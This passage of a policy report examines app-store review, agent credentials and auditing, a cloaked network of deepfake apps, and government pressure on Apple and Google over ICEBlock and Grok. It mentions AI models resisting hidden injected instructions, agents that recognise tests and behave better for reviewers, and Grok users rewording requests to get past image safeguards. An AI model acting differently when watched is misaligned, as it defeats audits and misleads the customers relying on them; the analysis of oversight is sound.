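In Nguyen and Husain's scheme, organisations exchange keys in advance, which suits a group of universities better than a shop that regularly deals with agents it doesn't know. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, found in August that "no widely trusted issuer exists" for agent credentials on the open internet. The technical standards are ready, but no organisation has both the standing and the money to run such an issuer. A company that sells agents can certify its own, but it has no reason to certify agents that people run themselves.

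Reid and colleagues name Let's Encrypt as the closest precedent. It spread widely partly because it certified only control of a domain, which a machine can check in seconds. An issuer that did the same for agents could confirm who holds a key, quickly and almost for free, but dishonest operators would get certificates as easily as phishers do now. The issuer would also have to limit how many certificates one person could get, or at least link them to that person. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

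Revocation is also difficult because an issuer cannot reliably tell everyone who might rely on a credential that it has been cancelled. Current systems instead use credentials that expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues think suit long-running agents poorly. This seems a smaller obstacle than they suggest, because software can renew credentials automatically, as many websites already do, but someone still has to notice an agent's misconduct and refuse to renew its credential.

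### When the agent changes after the test

Suppose an auditor gives an AI travel agent 1,000 test bookings and it makes no serious mistakes. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, because an agent that failed that often would pass all 1,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A million bookings could still include about 3,000 serious mistakes. The calculation applies only to the version tested.

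The operator might then switch to a cheaper model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool for cancelling bookings. Changing the model alone can make a large difference. In Nguyen and Husain's tests without added checks, two of the five models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them in 93% of trials. A good audit result for that third model would have been useless to anyone dealing with an agent that had since switched to one of the first two. Changes also interact, since a cancellation tool may be safe only with a model that asks for confirmation. An agent with four possible models, five sets of instructions and ten optional tools has 4 × 5 × 2^10 = 20,480 possible configurations, far too many to test one by one.

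An issuer could tie the audit result to exact versions of the model, instructions and tools, so that any change cancels it. But then correcting a spelling mistake would require a new audit, and operators might put off security fixes to avoid another audit. The rule would also miss changes that the operator doesn't make. A company that rents out a model can update it under the same name, and a tool on someone else's server can start returning different results. The agent's surroundings change too. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, but six months later competes with dozens for the same few places.

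A more practical rule would require a new audit only for major changes, such as a different model or new power to spend money. Operators would then have an incentive to describe major changes as minor ones. To catch this, the issuer could pose as an ordinary customer and test agents without warning, much as SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with email addresses that the sites couldn't recognise as belonging to a test.

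## Apps that change after review on the App Store and Google Play

App stores have long experience with developers who change their software after it passes review. In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains. Apps in the network had passed review as pet-portrait makers, language tutors or workout coaches, but they gave some users tools for turning ordinary photos of people into pornography.

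### What reviewers see

A developer sends Apple or Google a packaged copy of the app with a description, screenshots, contact details and, if users have to log in, a test account. Automated tools scan the code for malware and forbidden functions, and a human reviewer may open the app and try its main features. Some apps also need documents. Apple's *App Review* requires a regulator's clearance for apps that work with medical hardware, and permission for apps that use someone else's trademark.

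Review is quick. Apple has long told developers that it finishes about 90% of reviews within a day, while Google tells them to allow up to a week, or longer in unusual cases. In May 2021, at the trial of Epic Games' lawsuit over Apple's control of the App Store, an Apple manager testified that about 500 reviewers handled around 100,000 submissions a week, or one every 12 minutes per reviewer in a 40-hour week. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 175,000 a week. With the same number of reviewers, each submission would get less than seven minutes. Apple says AI tools now help by spotting similar apps and suspicious changes in updates.

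Internal messages made public in Epic's lawsuit also show that people inside Apple doubted whether app review could stop a determined attacker. Eric Friedman, who led an anti-fraud unit at Apple, compared the store's defences to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. He also likened app review to the person who greets tourists at a Hawaiian airport, rather than the drug-sniffing dog. But Epic chose these messages because they helped its case, and someone who works on fraud mostly sees what review has missed. Apple won most of the case, and the judge accepted security as a legitimate reason for controlling how people get apps.

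Reviewers inspect the copy of an app that the developer submits, but much of what a user sees comes later from the developer's own server. A newspaper can't wait for a review of every article, and many companies try out a new feature on a few users before giving it to everyone. The stores therefore let apps fetch new content, as long as this doesn't change what the app is for.

AI image apps are especially hard to inspect because the model usually runs on a server. The app on the phone only has to send a photo and display the result, and it can use the same code whether the result is a cartoon dog or pornography.

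A developer can deceive reviewers by replacing an app's content for everyone after approval, but a reviewer who opened the app again a week later would notice. The developer can also use cloaking, which means having the server send different content to different people at the same time. If the app showed its hidden content to a random 5% of visitors, a reviewer would have about a 95% chance of seeing it in 59 independent visits (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). But if only people who arrived by a particular route were shown the hidden content, a reviewer could visit a thousand times by other routes and never see it.

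### The network that WIRED found

One of the apps, Viefur, offered to turn photos of pets into human-like characters. Patel (2026) reports in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* that each downloaded copy contacted a server, which instructed it to show either the advertised features or explicit ones. Some of the explicit templates depicted sexual assault. Paul Bouchaud of the nonprofit AI Forensics, who examined the apps' code, couldn't establish every condition that led to the explicit version. One trigger appeared to be downloading the app through an ad for deepfakes on Facebook or Instagram, which a store's reviewer would normally have no reason to do.

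Researchers found the apps by following links from thousands of explicit video ads, according to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains Posing as Pet Photo and Workout* (2026), a summary of WIRED's article. Bouchaud dated the apps by their domain registrations, which began towards the end of 2025 and peaked in spring 2026, when the operator was at one point registering about 30 app websites a week. WIRED, quoted in Tsai's *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026), estimated that the network had been publishing apps for around a year.

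In September, 27 of the apps were on Google Play, with more than 350,000 downloads in total. Many were rated for all ages. One called DiffAI had more than 100,000 downloads, and a user had warned in a public review that it contained templates for child sexual abuse material. Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it. Apple removed 19, including Viefur, after WIRED sent it details. Similar ads and apps were still appearing when WIRED finished its investigation.

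Apple said in a statement, reproduced in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), that the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that developers had then changed the website that supplied their content. In Bouchaud's account, the server sent different versions to different users. Both could be true, since the operator might have started sending the explicit version to some users only after approval. If Apple's explanation is complete, its reviewers could have caught the apps by opening them again, but if Bouchaud is right, they might have had to click on the ads first.

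Developers had already used this disguise in 2024, when Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, found four apps that looked like harmless photo editors in Apple's store while their makers promoted them on Facebook and Instagram as tools for undressing women. iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it* reported that Apple removed two more apps advertised on Meta's platforms, Kromix and MaskAI, in August 2026. Apple could therefore have learned well before November that a developer's ads may reveal more about an app than its store page does.

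### Who earned money, and who had already been told

Several companies earned or could have earned money from the network. WIRED traced the apps and domains to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology Limited, whose public connections to the tools seemed to disappear after WIRED contacted it. Viefur charged about $4 for 130 digital coins. Meta sold the ads, and users could pay through Apple Pay and Google Pay. It's unclear how much Apple and Google made. They take up to 30% of purchases made through their stores' billing systems, but earn much less, if anything, on ordinary card payments made with Apple Pay or Google Pay.

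Meta says it had already sent the operator, KeLing, a cease-and-desist letter and, when KeLing didn't comply, barred it from buying ads in 2025. Yet Bot Mutiny reports that Bouchaud found tens of thousands of ads linked to the network from the start of 2026 onwards. Bouchaud said the operator had used false payer names and hundreds of disposable apps and domains. After WIRED shared its list of domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

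Meta's ban achieved little because the operator had other names to use. Apple's removal of 19 apps may have the same weakness. If the operator can publish dozens of apps in a week, losing 19 is a minor setback unless Apple can also identify the operator's next developer account.

### Apps that hid nothing

Many apps can produce these images without any disguise. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* that it had found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could show a clothed woman naked or in very little clothing, with 38 available in both. It tested the apps with AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

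The group used a more systematic method for *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, which it published in April. It entered seven search terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", in each store and tested the first ten results for each term. About 40% of the apps could undress women in images. Both stores also ran ads for such apps among the results, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more of them.

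In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (2026), Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, of Cornell and Georgetown universities, studied apps that put one person's face on another's body. They collected 420 apps by searching for "face swap", of which 155 worked and let users combine two still pictures of their own choice. They gave each of these apps four pairs of AI-generated images, each with the face of a clothed person and a nude body. They varied sex and skin tone because some nudity filters work less well for some groups, and they paid for a subscription where an app required one. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, 109 apps could produce the images and 16 more refused only some of the attempts, which leaves 30 that refused all four.

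| Test | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January: apps found | 47 | 55 |
| Removals that followed | 28 (27 by the group's count) | 31 |
| Tech Transparency Project, April: share of search results | 18 of 46 (39%) | 20 of 49 (41%) |
| Removals that followed | 15 | 7 |
| Daffalla and colleagues: share of face-swap apps without safeguards | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) |

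These percentages don't measure how often app review fails overall. The Tech Transparency Project used search terms that were likely to turn up bad apps, and it counted some apps that only put women in bikinis. Daffalla and colleagues studied one type of app, and 43 of the apps they had collected were no longer at the same store address by the time they tested them, perhaps because the stores had taken some down.

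In one respect, the face-swap results are even more damaging to the stores than WIRED's findings. None of these apps advertised itself as a tool for making nudes, and the study contains no evidence that their developers changed them after approval. A reviewer could have exposed most of the 109 by uploading two test pictures. The most likely explanation is that reviewers check whether an app does what its description promises and seldom try to misuse it.

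Some developers said they hadn't tried to deceive anyone. A dress-up app from the Polish company Bizo Mobile, with more than 10 million downloads, detected that it had produced a nude image, blurred it and offered a button to view it. A representative told the Tech Transparency Project that the app "should not behave in this way", and the company released a stricter Android version that day. When the group retested two other apps in April, they no longer produced nudes but still produced bikini pictures. Daffalla and colleagues want stores and lawmakers to require safety filters in all such apps. This seems sensible because a reviewer can test for a filter in minutes. The rule wouldn't catch an app like Viefur, but it would catch many apps whose developers were careless rather than deceptive.

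Google's spokesman said the company investigates and acts when people report violations. Apple declined to comment on the April findings. Neither company explained why its store's own search and advertising systems had promoted apps that broke the store's rules.

Commission probably explains little of the stores' tolerance for apps that exist mainly to undress people. The apps in the January report had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so at 30% the two stores would have received at most about $35 million. But the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), published in October, identified 135 apps with total revenue of $3.9 billion. This figure is probably so much larger because the group also searched for general terms such as "AI photo editor", which bring up very popular apps. Much of that revenue must come from harmless uses.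 A store could therefore lose far more commission by expelling a popular editor that lacks a filter than by expelling a dedicated undressing app.

For the October report, the group also set up accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, some with parental controls. All of the accounts could download dozens of the apps. Parental controls didn't block these downloads because the controls rely on age ratings, which depend on developers' own descriptions of their apps.

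### What Apple's figures measure

Apple's best evidence that review works is the number of submissions and developers it turns away. In 2025 it rejected more than 2 million of 9.1 million submissions, about 22%. It closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused 138,000 developer applications. It also removed nearly 59,000 apps for bait-and-switch, such as puzzle or calculator apps that their developers later altered for financial fraud.

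The 2 million rejections show that review is more than a formality, but not how many bad apps get through. Reviewers could have caught 95% of 2.1 million bad submissions or half of 4 million. The total also includes honest apps with faults such as a missing privacy notice, and a developer who fails three times adds three to the count. If the number rises next year, the cause could be more fraud, better detection or stricter reviewers.

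The 59,000 removals are better evidence of missed fraud, because every one of those apps had passed review. The figure is a minimum, since Apple can count only the apps it found. Apple reported only 22,000 rejections for hidden or undocumented features. The two categories don't match exactly, but the figures suggest that Apple finds more of this deception after approval than before it. That is partly a success for its monitoring. How serious the failure was depends on how long the 59,000 apps were available and how many people used them, but Apple's figures don't include either.

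Researchers could estimate the total number of bad apps, including undiscovered ones, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 50 bad apps, another team finds 40, and 10 apps are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's apps, so it probably found about a fifth of all bad apps, which puts the total at about 200. The method works only if the searches are independent. If both teams use the same search terms, they will find many of the same apps, and the estimate will be too low.

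A better measure would be to test a random sample of approved apps as an ordinary customer and publish the share that break the rules. Apple could do this itself or let an outside auditor do it, but the tester would have to reach the apps by the same routes as real customers.

### Guideline 2.5.19

Apple revised its review guidelines on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October report. Guideline 2.5.19 restates the ban on apps that behave differently after approval than during review (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*). Developers who break it risk losing both the app and their place in Apple's developer programme, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*.

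Apple also changed guideline 1.2, on user-generated content, to mention intimate images made without the subject's consent. Rijo noticed that Apple's announcement was firmer than the rule. The announcement referred to content that apps must "proactively prevent and remove". The guideline lists such images among the problems with apps that host user-generated content, but requires much the same safeguards as before, such as a filter and a way to report offensive material.

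Apple says its store had already banned both undressing apps and bait-and-switch. Tsai, who develops Mac software, objected that a more explicit ban doesn't help reviewers detect anything, and that App Review can only punish this kind of deception afterwards. He is mostly right, though a clearer rule makes it harder for a developer to plead ignorance, and the threat of losing every app may deter a company with a real business to protect. The threat will have less effect on someone who treats accounts as disposable. WIRED was still finding new apps from the network around the start of November, but two weeks is too short to judge the rule.

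### Developers expelled without an explanation

Harsher penalties for deception also do more harm to developers who are wrongly accused. In two posts that Tsai quotes, Phillip Shoemaker, who ran App Review until 2016, criticised Apple over terminations under section 3.2(f) of its developer agreement, which deals with dishonest conduct. In one notice under that section, sent to the developer of an AI photo app, Apple alleged a pattern of manipulative or misleading behaviour and listed what that can include, but named no app, version or date and included no screenshot. Shoemaker says the developer had done none of the things listed.

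Shoemaker wrote the guidelines and deliberately kept them vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and dishonest developers couldn't search the wording for loopholes. He argues that this is fair only if reviewers tell developers what they saw. In his time, he says, a separate fraud team issued these terminations, and only for real fraud such as payment fraud or fake ratings. Since about mid-2026, he has seen App Review issue them itself. That would let reviewers who are tired of a developer's tenth resubmission decide whether the developer is dishonest.

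Shoemaker's evidence is limited because he left Apple a decade ago and is inferring its current procedure from the cases he sees. Developers who feel wronged are more likely to contact him than those who know they cheated, and a guilty developer would also deny everything. But his complaint about the notice doesn't depend on this developer's innocence, because nobody can answer an accusation without being told what they allegedly did. Apple told the Tech Transparency Project that it expels developers who add undressing features after review, but that doesn't explain why the notice lacked detail.

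Apple might reasonably worry that a full explanation would teach cheats how it catches them. It could still tell the developer the app, the date and the behaviour without revealing how it detected that behaviour. A developer running an ordinary test of a new feature could then explain that.

Such mix-ups could be common, because honest apps also show different things to different people. If a store had 2 million apps, 1% of which deceived reviewers, a detection tool that flagged 90% of the deceptive apps and 1% of the honest ones would flag 18,000 deceptive apps and 19,800 honest ones. (These percentages are invented.) A store that closed accounts based only on the tool's flags would be wrong more than half the time, so a person has to check each case, preferably someone other than the reviewer who raised it.

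### Testing an agent that can treat testers differently

A store that wanted to vet AI agents would probably give each one a set of tasks and watch what it did, but the agent's developer could influence what the store saw. The developer usually controls the server that receives each request, and so could give the reviewer's account a careful model and everyone else a cheaper one. Some AI models can also recognise that they are in a test, so an agent might behave better for a reviewer without its developer having arranged it. In either case, the store would learn very little from a thousand faultless test bookings about how often the agent fails with customers.

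Unannounced tests by people posing as customers would partly solve this problem, if the testers came through the same ads as real customers. A store could pay for a few hundred of these tests a year for each popular agent and compare the results with what its reviewers saw. The tests would work less well on an agent that misbehaves only with a few chosen victims, since a tester is unlikely to be one of them.

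Stores can also rely on limits that don't require them to predict an agent's behaviour. An iPhone blocks an app from reading the contacts list until the owner gives permission, whatever the app's server sends. Similarly, a bank could enforce a spending cap on an agent, and an email service could let it read messages but not delete them. Such limits don't prevent harm that an agent can cause with the access it legitimately needs. Viefur, for example, needed only a photo, which its users chose to upload.

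Removing an agent from a store may not stop it either. When Apple and Google took down some of the undressing apps during the Tech Transparency Project's October investigation, the copies on the test phones kept working. Similarly, if a user had already connected an agent to an email account and a payment card, the agent could keep using both after its removal from the store, until the email service and the bank cancelled its access.

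## Governments and store owners deciding which apps stay: ICEBlock, Grok and Android developer checks

Apple and Google run the main app stores for almost every smartphone outside China, so anyone who wants an app removed needs to persuade only two companies. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the US Justice Department, three senators and a city attorney all tried to get apps removed this way. Apple and Google also sell AI assistants, which gives them commercial reasons to restrict other companies' agents.

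### ICEBlock

ICEBlock was an iPhone app that let people anonymously report the current location of officers from ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, to other users nearby. Members of the Trump administration criticized the app after CNN reported on it in June 2025. On 24 September, a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas, and two detainees died.

Apple removed ICEBlock on 2 October. Attorney General Pam Bondi took credit the same day, telling Fox Business that her department had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app" and that the app put officers at risk (*Apple takes down ICE tracking apps after pressure from Bondi DOJ*). In a public statement reproduced in Tsai (2025), *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, Apple cited information from law enforcement about safety risks and said it had removed similar apps too. According to Police1, a news site for police officers,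 Apple told the developer, Joshua Aaron, by email that the app's purpose was to give out officers' locations, which someone could use to harm them.

The evidence that ICEBlock had helped the gunman was thin. The FBI's director said that the gunman had looked up apps that track ICE. By December, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Press Apple, Google Over Apps Used to Track Law Enforcement* (2025) was stating that he had used ICEBlock itself to follow officers' movements. But he attacked a government office, which he could have found without an app. Apple didn't have to wait for proof that the app had caused a death, since a live map of officers could obviously help someone ambush them. But if the risk was that obvious, it's hard to see why the app passed review in the first place.

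Apple has allowed some ways of reporting police locations and banned others. Tsai was surprised that ICEBlock had lasted so long, because Apple bans apps that crowdsource the locations of drunk-driving checkpoints and in 2019 removed a similar app that Hong Kong protesters used to track police. But Apple's own Maps app lets drivers report speed checks.

Google never had ICEBlock in its store. It removed similar apps, citing its own policies, and said that the Justice Department hadn't contacted it. In June 2026, Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, asked Apple and Google for their communications with the department and with the apps' developers. The committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Expands Investigation into Apple and Google* quotes his complaint about the companies' "eager compliance". Apple answered in July that it had removed ICEBlock because of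 concerns about officers' safety, including concerns that the administration had raised (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*).

### What the courts have done

American officials may criticise an app and ask a store to remove it, but the First Amendment forbids them from coercing the store. A developer who sues must also show that the pressure caused the removal, because a store is free to drop an app for its own reasons. Causation is hard to prove when only the store and the officials know what they said to each other.

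Aaron sued Bondi and other officials on 8 December 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* summarises both sides. The government argues that Aaron merely assumes its criticism led to the removal, and that no official said anything a reasonable person would take as a threat. Aaron replies that Bondi described the removal as compliance with her demand. He also says that four officials publicly warned him he was under investigation, and that he gave up plans for an Android version as a result. By mid-November 2026 the judge had not ruled on the government's motion to dismiss.

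Apple's July letter could help either side. In it, Apple confirms that the administration's concerns played a part in the decision, but presents the decision as its own judgement about safety.

Apple also removed Eyes Up, Mark Hodges's archive of users' videos of ICE operations, under a guideline against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content", and rejected his appeal. Hodges says that the app doesn't show officers' live locations and that his team vets each video before publishing it. In February 2026 the free-speech group FIRE sued the government on behalf of Hodges and Kae Rosado, whose Facebook group about ICE sightings Meta had taken down. In April a judge issued a temporary order, finding that officials' "thinly veiled threats" had probably violated the First Amendment. On 13 November FIRE announced in *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*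 that the government had agreed to make the order permanent.

The order bars officials from pressuring companies to suppress the app and the group, and requires the government to tell Apple and Meta about the ruling. But Hodges hadn't sued Apple, so the order doesn't require Apple to restore the app. Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reported three days later that Eyes Up was available on its website and on Google Play. A developer can therefore win against the government and still be unable to offer the app to new iPhone users.

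Eyes Up is also the clearer case of capture. Apple's safety argument for removing ICEBlock depended on live locations, which Eyes Up didn't provide.

### The request to remove X and Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the AI chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photos. Many did it on X, Musk's social network, where Grok posted the results publicly. In January, Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). In their letter, the senators contrasted the companies' inaction with their quick removal of apps that let people report sightings of ICE officers.

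Neither store removed either app, but Apple had acted out of public view. It told the senators, in a reply that NBC News obtained in April, that it had found both apps in breach of its guidelines and contacted their developers. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes Apple's account of what happened next. Apple decided that a new version of X had "substantially resolved its violations", but it rejected the new version of Grok and warned that it could remove the app. It approved Grok after further changes. Google's response is much less clear. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, which covered Apple's letter, noted that Google hadn't shared any reply to the senators.

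According to iThinkDifferent's *Apple warned xAI to fix Grok deepfakes or risk App Store removal*, xAI put stricter limits on Grok's image generation, improved its filtering of requests and added monitoring. Users made fewer explicit deepfakes, though some could still get around the safeguards by rewording their requests.

It's hard to say how much of this was Apple's doing. In the same weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, so xAI had strong reasons to act whatever Apple did. The best evidence for Apple's influence is that Apple rejected a version xAI offered as a fix, and xAI then made more changes.

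Rejecting an update to Grok doesn't stop the copies already on people's phones from producing images, because the model runs on xAI's servers. Only the threat of removal could put much pressure on xAI, and even removal would have left Grok's website and the installed copies working. Still, the threat let Apple ask for a change in how an AI system behaved without cutting off the millions of people who used it for other things. Removing ICEBlock was cruder, but Apple couldn't have asked Aaron to fix a feature that was his app's whole purpose.

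The secrecy is harder to defend. For three months outsiders could not tell whether Apple was enforcing its rules. This mattered because xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that Apple, which had built ChatGPT into Siri, favoured it in the App Store over rivals such as Grok. If Apple had removed Grok, xAI could have called it retaliation, and if Apple was lenient to avoid that accusation, it would have been treating Grok better than a small developer's app. Apple could have helped to address both suspicions by publishing what it required of xAI.

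Sherman (2026), a campaigner for the women's rights group UltraViolet, complains in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that both stores still offered Grok in December. Sherman counts Grok among the undressing apps and says that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from them. However, that figure is the total revenue of the apps in the Tech Transparency Project's October report, and the stores received only a share of it.

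### San Francisco's demand

In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters about 13 face-swapping apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's, that could produce nude images of real people. He demanded that the companies remove the apps, cut ties with their developers and stop taking a share of the payments. MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) reports that he argued the stores were "aiding and abetting" the sale of the images.

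Bondi and the senators had asked the stores to act against someone else's conduct, but Chiu said the stores might be breaking the law themselves. California prohibits knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding the creation of deepfake pornography without the subject's consent. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) points out that Chiu concentrated on the stores' payment systems rather than on how they moderate content. This probably matters because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people publish, but whether it protects them when they process the payments is less clear.

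Accounts of the deadline differ. Malwarebytes says the companies had 28 days to remove the apps. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's, says they had 28 days to contact the city and could face civil penalties.

*Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* reports that Apple responded at once, telling 9to5Mac that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. Apple said it had also told four other developers to fix their apps or risk removal. It did not account for the eighth app. Google again said that it acts on reports.

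Chiu's demand is the easiest of the three to hold to account because he named a law, and if he sued, Apple and Google could dispute his reading of it in court. The app developers have less protection. Apple can remove their apps to avoid a lawsuit it would have won, and the developers may never get to argue their side.

### Identity checks for Android developers

Android phones have always let people install apps from outside Google Play, after some warnings. If Google removed an app, its developer could still offer it on their own website or in another store. In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android devices, those that come with Google's own apps, would normally install an app only if its developer had registered with Google, wherever the app came from.

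A developer must give Google a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and may have to upload an official identity document. Companies also need a business identification number and a verified website. The developer then lists the unique name of each app and proves ownership by submitting a copy signed with the app's private key. A full account costs $25. Google opened registration to all developers in March 2026. It scheduled enforcement to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and from 2027 in other countries.

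Google defends the identity checks as a way to fight malware, saying it had found over 50 times more malware from sources on the internet than among apps on Google Play. A scammer whose app Google blocks can return the next day under another name, and identity checks should make that slower and more expensive. Google compared the process to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the bag search, and said it would not review the apps' contents.

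The malware figure shows where the danger is greater, but not how much of it identity checks would remove. Google Play has required developers to verify their identity for several years, yet 27 apps from the deepfake network that WIRED investigated still got into the store. Someone willing to pay for stolen documents or a stranger's account can pass the checks, which would probably do more to stop careless or poor criminals than organised ones.

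Open-source developers objected strongly. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, builds many of its apps from their public code and signs them itself. It said it couldn't force volunteer developers to register with Google, and that registering their apps in its own name would mean taking control of them. Other critics worried about developers who need to stay anonymous. Someone who writes an app like ICEBlock in a country with a harsher government may not want any company to hold a copy of their passport, because the government could demand it.

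After these complaints Google added exceptions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without an identity document, but can share their apps with no more than 20 devices. Anyone can still install an unregistered app from a computer with Google's developer tools. Google also designed an "advanced flow" that lets experienced users allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. They must first turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone, wait a day, and confirm their identity with a fingerprint or PIN.

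The one-day wait is a clever defense against a common fraud, in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and rushes them into installing an app. It harms a determined user much less than a ban would. But a small developer will lose most potential users if each has to wait a day, so in practice unregistered apps remain available under the exception but can't compete.

The developer checks also weaken the main protection Android users had against capture. If Google can cancel a developer's registration, it can block an app from other stores as well as its own, and a government that wants the app removed has a reason to ask Google to do so. Google has described the system as only an identity check. A promise to keep it that way would be more convincing if developers could appeal to someone outside Google.

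### Rival assistants on Apple's and Google's phones

Apple has Siri and Google has Gemini, and in January 2026 the companies agreed that Google's models would power future versions of Siri. A rival assistant can be available in both companies' app stores and still be much less useful than Siri or Gemini if the phone's owner can't summon it with a button, or if it can't read the screen and operate other apps.

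The iPhone's side button is a simple example. Holding it down opens Siri. In December 2025, when a Japanese competition law on smartphones took effect, Apple let users in Japan assign the button to another company's voice assistant, but it didn't offer the choice elsewhere. Technical difficulty can't have been the reason for limiting it to Japan, since the feature worked there.

Google's restriction is easier to justify. Android has an accessibility service, built for disabled people, that lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. An AI agent could use it to book a taxi. Google Play's rules forbid apps from using the service to plan and carry out actions on their own. Google has good reason to be careful, because malware uses the same service to empty bank accounts. But in early 2026 Google gave Gemini its own way to operate certain apps on some Pixel and Samsung phones,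 including ride-hailing and food-ordering apps. If rivals can't apply for the same access on the same terms, the security rule also protects Gemini from competition.

Apple's treatment of AI coding apps is more ambiguous. In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple had held up updates to Replit and Vibecode, which create apps from a user's description. Apple relied on an old rule against apps that run new code to change what they do. The rule exists partly to stop apps from passing review and then turning into something else, and an app that writes other apps is hard to review because it can also produce things Apple hasn't seen. Apple also benefits when people make apps with its own coding tool, Xcode, and release them through its store, because Xcode runs only on Macs and Apple takes a commission on apps that go through the store.

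Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Apple and Google must give other companies free access to the phone features that their own services use. They may restrict access to protect the phone's integrity, but only with strictly necessary and proportionate measures, which they must justify. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what the access rule requires of Google, including which Android features used by Gemini it must open to other AI companies. The act also made Apple allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU. Apple still runs a basic check on every app in those stores, so it keeps some power to block apps.

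Britain has relied more on negotiation. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status", which lets it impose rules on each company's mobile business. In February 2026 it proposed to accept commitments from them instead. Both companies offered to review and rank apps fairly and not to misuse data collected from developers during review, and Apple offered a clearer process for requesting access to iPhone features. Commitments are quicker to put in place than rules, but the regulator cannot punish a company for breaking a commitment unless it first imposes a rule.

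These measures mainly help against commercial capture. A duty to treat rivals equally wouldn't have kept ICEBlock in the App Store, because Apple had no competing app. Other app stores on the iPhone might have helped, provided Apple didn't block the app there too.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Legal basis | Reasons | Appeal | Other ways to get the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEBlock | Apple's rules, after a Justice Department demand | Public statement and email to the developer | Lawsuit against officials, undecided in mid-November | None for new users |
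| Eyes Up | Apple's rules, after government threats | Apple named a guideline to the developer | Apple refused; a court later restrained the government | Website and Google Play |
| Grok | Apple's rules, after a request from senators | Secret until April 2026 | xAI could submit a new version | Never removed; also on the web |
| San Francisco's 13 apps | California law, according to the city | City's letters and Apple's statement | Apple gave four developers a chance to fix their apps | Varied by app |
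| Unregistered Android apps | Google's rules | Published in advance | The developer can register | Advanced flow or a computer |

ICEBlock's users had the fewest alternatives. Aaron had made neither a website nor an Android version, so, as Tsai observed, Apple's decision alone would eventually end the service. People who already had the app could keep it, but couldn't update it or move it to a new phone. An AI agent's developer can reduce this risk by also offering the agent through a website, since most of the work happens on a server, though this would help the developer of a harmful agent just as much.

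Company size seems to have affected how much Apple engaged with each developer. Apple spent weeks telling xAI what was wrong with Grok, but gave Hodges only the name of a guideline and a refusal. The apps themselves may explain some of the difference, because Grok had many legitimate uses and a fault that xAI could fix. But Hodges could also have changed Eyes Up if Apple had told him which videos or features it objected to.

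Apple publishes yearly counts of the apps that governments ask it to remove, but the counts don't show whether an official cited a law or made a threat. If Apple and Google published the requests themselves, including informal ones, a developer like Aaron would have evidence of what the government said, and officials might be more careful about what they asked for.

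## Card networks against counterfeit drugs, adult sites and an AI image site

Most shops that take cards have no contract with Visa or Mastercard, unlike app developers, who have one with Apple. A shop that loses its card payments may never learn which company in the chain made the decision. Even so, pressure through the card networks has put some illegal sellers out of business and made websites with lawful but disputed material rewrite their rules.

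### How a network's rule reaches a shop

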